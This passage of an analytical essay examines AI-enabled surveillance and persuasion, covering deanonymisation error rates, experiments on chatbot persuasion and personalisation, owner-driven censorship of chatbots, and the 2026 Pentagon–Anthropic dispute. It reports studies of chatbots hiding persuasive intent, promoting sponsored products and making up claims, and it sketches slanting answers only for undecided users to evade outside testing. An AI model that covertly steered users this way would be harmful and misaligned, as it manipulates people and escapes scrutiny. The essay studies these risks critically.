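Precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

T is the share of matchable accounts that the system identifies correctly, and W is the share of them that it links to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match that it still links to somebody. When matches are rare, π is tiny, and the reliability of the system's identifications depends almost entirely on F.

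Lermen and colleagues report that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system would still find 9% of matchable people, and 90% of the names it gave would be correct. There is good reason to doubt this, because the system could wrongly name only about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure so small a rate. If the rate were one in 5,000, about 96% of the names would be wrong.

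### Predicting what people will do

These experiments all concern facts that are already true. Predicting the future is much harder, judging from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited the children's homes.

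The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they hadn't seen:

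R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

A formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. The variables were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. Better methods would probably not have helped much with these data, because the teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. For evictions and layoffs, the errors were largest for the families who experienced them, who are the people such predictions are meant to identify.

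The contest is limited evidence of what can be predicted from user archives. It took place in 2017, its data contained no private messages, and at least some of the outcomes would have been easier to predict closer to the time. An email from a landlord could reveal more about an eviction than thousands of survey answers from six years earlier. Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the data and the time gap.

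There is reason to expect that predicting a person's future from their writing will remain harder than inferring facts about their present. A person's city or profession has already affected what they write, so more text tends to narrow down the answer. Whether a mother will lose her job in six years depends partly on events that no archive contains because they haven't happened yet, such as her employer losing a big customer.

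A person who intends to join a strike on Friday may write about it on Tuesday. A government that reads the message learns of the plan and has to predict only whether the person will go through with it, which people often don't. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), 42 people played games with an AI agent and talked to it. They announced their decision in 646 rounds and did something else in 176 of them (27%). The stakes in a strike are higher, which could make people more committed or more likely to back out.

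### False alarms in a search for plotters

A test that flags people is less reliable when its targets are rarer. In the earlier example, one person in a thousand was organising against a government, and the test caught 99% of organisers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. About one in eleven of the people it flagged was an organiser. If 1,600 people in a country of 16 million are plotting against the government, or one in 10,000, the same test finds 1,584 of them and raises 159,984 false alarms, so only about 1% of the people it flags are plotters. False alarms far outnumber correct flags for the same reason as in the calculation about anonymous accounts, where matches were equally rare.

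Catching the last few plotters would hardly change this. What matters is how rarely the test flags innocent people:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Plotters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 159,984 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 15,998 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 50% |

None of the models in the inference experiments came close to an error rate of 0.01% when they had to judge everyone. A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's, but both tests would probably be wrong about a novelist who writes about assassinations.

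Investigators could also check the list by hand. At four hours per person, about 16,000 officials could finish it in one 40-hour week, and that is fewer than a fifth of the Stasi's full-time staff. A blackmailer like Montesinos doesn't have this problem, because he already knows his targets.

A ruler who is indifferent to innocent people could skip the checking and detain everyone on the list. That would be 1% of the population, including nearly all of the plotters. The authorities in Xinjiang detained a much larger share of the region's Turkic Muslims.

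The false alarms would not weaken the threat of prison much. Although nearly everyone in prison would be innocent, staying out of the plot would still be far safer than joining it, because the test flags 99 in 100 people who join and only one in 100 who don't.

This changes if the ruler repeats the test. If he runs it every month and it wrongly flags different people each time, he will have flagged about 11% of the innocent population, or 1.8 million people, within a year. Obedience then offers much less protection, and a large part of the country has an innocent relative in prison.

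## Whether knowing a person makes AI more persuasive

A ruler who could change people's minds would have less need to arrest or blackmail them. Personalised persuasion seems an obvious use for an archive of user data, because a model given someone's messages should be better at predicting which arguments will work on them. Many people already feared this kind of persuasion before chatbots existed, mostly because of Cambridge Analytica.

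### What Cambridge Analytica had

SCL, a British group of companies, sold its services to political campaigns under the brand Cambridge Analytica, which became notorious in 2018 for its use of Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had made a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people used. The app also collected data about its users' Facebook friends, so it gathered data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used people's Likes to predict their personality traits, and his company supplied SCL with data on about 30 million American voters.

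Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated for three years and examined 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) doubted SCL's boast that it held over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The letter lists some of the company's datasets from September 2015:

- voter files with about 50 data points on each of 160 million people
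- consumer data with about 500 data points on each of 160 million people
- more consumer data, with 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people
- 570 Facebook Likes and 10 personality measures for each of 30 million people

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all of these, and each would have had about 4,100 data points. The list is incomplete, but the boast was probably an exaggeration. Much of the data was also ordinary commercial information that other campaigns could buy.

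SCL's methods were ordinary too. Its staff used free, widely available software to score people on traits such as party loyalty, and grouped similar people as targets for advertisements. The ICO thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The ICO found no involvement by SCL in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

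A former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had requested the findings objected in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow to count as a full report. It left out, for example, a Channel 4 News investigation into the Trump campaign's attempts to discourage African Americans from voting. More important for the question of persuasion, the ICO investigated how SCL handled data and did not run the experiment needed to test whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

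### How experimenters measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, hear arguments for it, and then rate it again. Researchers compare them with a control group that heard no such arguments. If the ratings run from 0 to 100, the effect in percentage points is

Effect = average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group

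An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a few people changed their minds completely. The effect is also a change in opinions, whereas Dahl's M measures what people do.

When people answer on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often report *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement after debating it with a human. The odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. If debating an AI instead raises the odds by 81%, they become 1.21, which means 55% of people agree, or 15 more in every hundred.

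### A debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 ten-minute online debates about subjects such as school uniforms. Each of the 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

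The baseline was debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in those debates. Without the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

The 81.2% compares an AI that had personal data with humans who did not, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the data. Measuring that benefit requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the advantage at 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The six facts may therefore have helped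 a great deal or not at all, and 150 debates in each condition were too few to tell.

### Personal data compared with other methods

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) got a clearer answer from a much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes.

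The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. In the simplest, they added the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it to the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included these answers and nine further details, such as age and political party. Finally, they trained a second model on the same kinds of data to choose the most persuasive of several replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and none of the three methods ever increased it by more than one point.

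Other changes made a larger difference:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o with its March 2025 version | 3.50 |

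The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably came from *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers.

Most of these changes seem to have worked by getting more factual claims into the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. Telling the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts made it more persuasive, even though the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to make up information made it no more persuasive than telling it to use facts.

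A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### AI against champions and canvassers

Even if personal data add so little, an AI that knows nothing about people might still persuade them better than any human could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue using information.

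The AI models' strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI models moved people by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and random members of the public by 4.7. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, reduced the AI's advantage but did not eliminate it.

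The AI's main advantage was speed. It answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

In a separate test, Claude and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, and the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher. Dahl's measure applies directly because giving is an action, and Claude's M was 0.06 higher. But donors gave up at most £1, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to inform on a friend.

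The effects on opinions had mostly disappeared when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation test, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### Why personal information adds so little

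Tailoring an argument can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Let y(m) be how far an argument m moves a particular person, and let E be the average over everyone. The most that tailoring can add is

Gain = E[max y(m)] − max E[y(m)]

In the first term, each person gets the argument that works best on them, while in the second, everyone gets the argument that works best on average.

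Suppose there are two arguments about a tax. The first would move half of the population by 12 points and the second would move them by 10, while for the other half the figures are reversed. If everyone hears the first argument, the average shift is 11 points. If each person hears the argument that works better on them, the average is 12, so knowing perfectly which argument suits whom adds one point. If the model picks the better argument only 60% of the time, the average is 11.2 and the gain falls to 0.2 points.

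The small gain of 0.43 points makes sense if most people find roughly the same facts convincing. It is also consistent with the debate experiment, whose wide confidence interval includes effects that small. In that experiment, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one.

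A chatbot with no archive of a person's data still learns about them during the conversation. If someone objects that a policy would hurt small shops, the chatbot can address that objection next. An archive adds only what the person would not have revealed in the conversation.

Earlier, smaller experiments had conflicting results. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them. One found no significant benefit from adding demographic and political data to GPT-4's instructions, another found that messages adapted to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive, and a third found a slight advantage for political advertisements rewritten to suit personality. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a chatbot that personalised its arguments did worse than a fixed written argument, but one that combined personalisation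 with statistics did better. The 2025 experiment on British adults was much larger than these, which is a good reason to trust it over them, at least for short conversations about politics.

### Years of messages and repeated conversations

None of these experiments gave a model anything like a user archive. Nine demographic and political details and a short explanation of an opinion reveal far less about a person than years of private messages would. An archive might show that a man supports a policy only because his brother's business depends on it, and that he and his brother have stopped speaking. A model could use those facts in ways it couldn't use his age. There is little research on this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

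*MERIT* (2026) describes an AI system that uses its memory of past conversations to persuade customers over several years, mainly to sell insurance. After each conversation, it stores a summary, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, and a record of which strategies have worked, such as logical or emotional appeals. Before it replies, it looks up the eight most relevant lessons from earlier conversations. A good salesperson remembers similar things about a client, but software could do so for every client at once. Building such a memory is easier than showing that it changes real customers' minds.

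An AI's memory of people could also lead them to reveal more. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, followed 24 people through ten sessions with a conversational agent that remembered them. How well people thought the agent remembered them was linked to how much they later disclosed, and how much they disclosed was linked to how much they enjoyed later sessions. But people's sense of being remembered also depended on how the relationship had gone so far, and the study was too small to settle which came first. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) gives another reason for caution, citing experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

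Most experiments also involve a single conversation, while people may talk to a chatbot every day. Suppose that one conversation moves someone by 10 points, that 40% of any shift remains after a month, and that a new conversation every month adds another 10 points. The total shift just after each conversation then approaches a value x:

x = 10 + 0.4x

x is therefore about 17 points. This is well short of the control over all of a person's opinions that Amodei fears. The sum could be too low, because the later follow-up suggests that a small part of the effect fades much more slowly. It could also be too high, because a person may get bored with the subject or start to distrust the chatbot. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations with the same people over four weeks, is a step towards finding out, but four weeks are still far from years.

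The effect of knowing a person may also depend on the subject. Adults have usually heard many arguments about immigration or taxes, but they may know almost nothing about a medicine or a pension plan. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that tests of personalised persuasion have mostly concerned political opinions, although people also use chatbots to learn about subjects they have no firm view on. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants discussed a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. A chatbot that has read someone's complaints about work for two years should have a greater advantage in that discussion than in a debate about school uniforms.

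### People who don't know that someone wants to persuade them

People in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and the topic often makes it obvious that the chatbot is arguing for a side. Someone who asks an assistant to recommend a laptop has no such warning. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that promoted sponsored products to shoppers. Without a label or warning, about 61% chose a sponsored product. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and warned people in advance, 55.5% still chose one, which was not significantly lower.

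When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the rate fell to 40.7%. A chatbot that hides its intention to persuade probably can't push a product too openly, which may make it less persuasive. An archive could reduce this problem, because a recommendation that fits a person's known tastes looks like ordinary good service. The experiment did not test this.

### Changing the answers for everyone

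A chatbot's owner does not need an archive to influence its users. The owner can change the model so that it gives everyone a different answer. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods companies use to stop models from giving harmful answers work equally well for censorship and propaganda. The owner can intervene at three stages:

1. **Training data.** The owner removes unwanted material before the model learns from it. This is expensive, but the model then can't easily produce what it never learned.
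2. **Post-training.** The owner rewards the answers it prefers, or trains the model to follow a set of written principles. This takes much less computing power.
3. **Use.** The owner adds hidden instructions to every conversation, called a system prompt, or uses a filter to block certain answers. This is cheap and quick, but the change is more superficial.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to produce content that follows "socialist core values". The internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are acceptable, and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse to answer. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and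 repeat the party's position on Taiwan.

The effects can spread to models that the Chinese government does not control. Ball and Hackemann cite research that found Western models censored their answers when people wrote to them in simplified Chinese. The developers probably did not intend this, but the models had learned from Chinese text already shaped by censorship.

A single owner can also change what a chatbot says. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and Grok's tone soon changed. In May 2025, Grok also began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann consider this a deliberate change to promote Musk's politics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. Even if xAI is right, the episode shows that very few people are needed to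 change what a chatbot tells all of its users.

Governments can also pressure owners. Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. People will disagree about which of these changes are legitimate, since every company has to decide what its model should say. The examples concern what the models say and don't measure how far they moved anyone's opinions.

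### Whether the model matters more than the archive

Control of the model appears to matter much more than personal data for changing the opinions of a whole population. In the 2025 experiment, the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was eight times the average benefit of personal information. The owner of a popular chatbot also doesn't have to find an audience, because it can change the answers to questions that users already ask.

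That power has limits. If a tenth of voters had one persuasive conversation and 1.9 points of its effect remained on election day, average opinion would move by 0.19 points. That could decide a very close election, but it wouldn't make a population obedient. Users can also switch to a competitor, unless a government blocks the alternatives. Smaller developers can build persuasive models too. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by having another model choose its replies.

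The archive is more useful for choosing whom to persuade than for tailoring arguments to them. The experiments measured the benefit of tailoring arguments to people chosen at random, so they are a poor guide to what a campaign could achieve by selecting its targets. In the 2025 experiment, the most persuasive combination of methods would have moved the average person by 15.9 points, but those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A party with access to an archive could find and focus on voters who disagree with it, have doubts and live in a marginal constituency. The archive would also be more useful for blackmail, which requires a damaging secret but no change of opinion.

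Someone who controls both the personal data and the AI could also make it harder to detect that the AI is steering users' opinions. Outsiders can discover that a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square by asking about it. But if the owner gave slanted answers only to users whose conversations suggested they were undecided, a researcher testing it from a new account would see nothing unusual.

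## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Americans' bulk data

Governments can often buy records about their citizens instead of demanding them from companies. *Bulk data* means records about many people, collected without suspicion of any particular person. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to press reports, the talks failed because the Department wanted to use Claude to analyse commercial bulk data about Americans.

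### What the government can get without a warrant

Data brokers collect records from phone apps, advertisers and shops and sell them to anyone who pays, including government agencies. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data from smartphones, some of them in the United States. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American data. The National Security Agency (NSA) has also acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic, which show the sites a computer contacted but not what the user wrote.

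In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court made an exception to the third-party doctrine for phone location records. The government had demanded the records in that case from a company, and the Defense Intelligence Agency interpreted the ruling as not covering data for sale on the open market. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not vote on it.

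Brokers usually sell location data under an advertising ID instead of a name, but this is weak protection. A phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday probably belongs to someone whose address and employer the government already knows. In a report declassified in 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned that purchased data now covered nearly everyone and could be used for blackmail.

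The government also holds a lot of data itself, which agencies traditionally kept separate. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order on "eliminating information silos". It told agencies to share records with each other and to give officials chosen by the president or agency heads access to all unclassified records. It also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud, and comparing records can help with this, for example by revealing that an agency is still paying a pension to someone who has died.

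The same records can serve other purposes. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for, and judges have since disagreed about whether this is legal. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit about their access continued.

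Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. This includes their messages with Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for those Americans. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Congress then renewed Section 702 for only two years, so it came up for renewal again in April 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic. Even if the law expires, collection can continue under approvals a special court has already granted, which last up to a year.

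### Anthropic's two restrictions

Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used versions called Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers have. By January 2026 the terms allowed it to use Claude for purposes such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a human decision.

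These restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't change Claude or shut it down after delivery. It also couldn't see what the Department typed into the model, so it might never have found out if the Department had broken its promises.

For a long time the restrictions caused no trouble. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

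While negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

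### The reported breakdown over commercial data

The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic, whose account of the final hours rests on unnamed sources. On Friday morning, Hegseth's team was reportedly ready to remove phrases such as "as appropriate" that had qualified the Pentagon's promises in earlier drafts. These phrases would have let the Pentagon reinterpret its promises later.

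By the afternoon, one disagreement remained. According to the Times, Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also lists Google searches, credit card transactions and questions people had asked chatbots. The major chatbot companies promise not to sell users' data, so these questions would presumably have come from other sources, such as browser extensions that copy what people type.

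Anthropic reportedly offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. In return, it wanted a legally binding guarantee that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, but the Pentagon refused. Anthropic was probably more willing to allow Claude's use on FISA material, even though it can include the text of private messages and much commercial data does not, because a court supervises collection under FISA, whereas an agency can buy commercial data without asking a judge.

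The court record confirms that mass surveillance was one of the two sticking points. It also contains Anthropic's argument that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Purchased data were therefore plausibly the final obstacle, but the details of Michael's demand are less certain than the contract terms and dates.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Department. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to The Decoder, the government had never used this label against an American company. Hegseth also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity"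 with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law gave him the power to impose this ban.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here." More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they remained in force.

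### What OpenAI and others accepted

According to the Times, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had called Michael on 25 February, and they outlined an agreement within a day. Altman announced it on the night of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but kept the right to build technical safeguards based on its own principles. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the same standard for classified work a few days earlier. Under Hegseth's January order, any other company that wanted a new AI contract with the Department had to accept it too.

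OpenAI's agreement drew heavy criticism, and on 2 March Altman published additional wording. It ruled out "intentionally" using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. On paper, OpenAI obtained something close to the guarantee that the Pentagon had reportedly refused Anthropic. In July OpenAI published principles describing its contracts as allowing "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

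How much this wording protects people depends on words such as "intentionally" and "mass". Suppose an analyst investigating a foreign agent has an AI model check the movements of everyone who came within 50 metres of the agent in Washington. The results could include thousands of Americans, yet the analyst could say he never meant to track any of them. Altman's wording also refers to existing law, so a dispute about it could again become a dispute about what the law allows.

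### The case for the Department

The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and pointed out that this was illegal. Its main objection was to a private company deciding what the military may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made the argument more calmly. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objected to it becoming part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. He argued that decisions about war belong to those most accountable to the American people, and voters can remove a president whose surveillance they dislike but not Amodei.

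The Department also had practical worries. Michael said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to a restriction. That would be hard to accept during an attack. He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that Claude had earlier refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

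The two incidents are less persuasive than the argument about who decides. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed to the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do with data the government may already lawfully obtain. For example, a model could combine the location records of a million phones with purchase records and web searches, and list everyone who had visited both a mosque and an immigration lawyer. The government might buy each dataset as lawfully as before, but it would learn far more from the data.

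Parnell's denial and the report of the demand could therefore both be true. If officials don't regard analysing purchased data as surveillance in the legal sense, they can sincerely reject mass surveillance and still want to analyse such data about millions of people. A promise to stay within the law gives those people little protection, because the law offers little protection for purchased data.

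Anthropic also objected on technical grounds, because it thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended if used for domestic surveillance. Amodei wrote that military decisions belonged to the Department, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. These offers suggest that Anthropic was not claiming a veto over military operations, although losing a supplier can still cause disruption if the military has come to depend on it.

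The most serious problem with Anthropic's position is that Congress, not a supplier, should normally fix gaps in the law. The company's restrictions were also less absolute than its public image suggested. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until 2025, pointed out that Amodei had not ruled out supporting fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable enough. She also thought Anthropic's demands largely matched existing US law, but her example was a directive requiring human judgment over autonomous weapons, which does not settle the disagreement about purchased data.

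### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin in California heard the challenge to the designation under the other law, Section 3252, along with the challenges to Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Lin's decision.

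| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
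| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the exclusion | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read it as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government had backed away from its claim that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The Department tests each new model before using it, and she found no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage.

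She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway. In the memo that was the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures also applied to agencies with no role in national security. When Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

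The government's other actions did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he thought Claude was dangerous. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin stressed that the Department could still choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

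The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of FASCSA when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why. The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252.

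Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as Section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The list in FASCSA begins with sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, so a reader could reasonably take "otherwise manipulate" to mean something similarly hostile. The majority replied that people can manipulate things without bad intent.

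Both courts applied the First Amendment to the same quarrel, so different laws don't explain why they disagreed about free speech. They disagreed partly because Lin also considered Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which went far beyond choosing a military supplier, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Department's supply chain. The government's motives are also hard to separate, because Amodei both refused the contract term and criticised what the Pentagon wanted in his statement of 26 February. Lin's explanation seems much stronger for the boycott, since a company that sells office furniture to the army creates no military risk by using Claude for its accounts. A dispute over a contract term is at least a plausible reason for the narrower exclusion.

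The majority's reading of "manipulate" could affect other companies. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agreement lets it add its own safeguards. Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's findings were reasonable, and it tends to defer to the government on national security, so these conditions may do little to restrain a determined secretary.

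### The rehearing request

On 13 October, Anthropic asked either the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reported in Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. By early December 2026 the court had not announced a decision.

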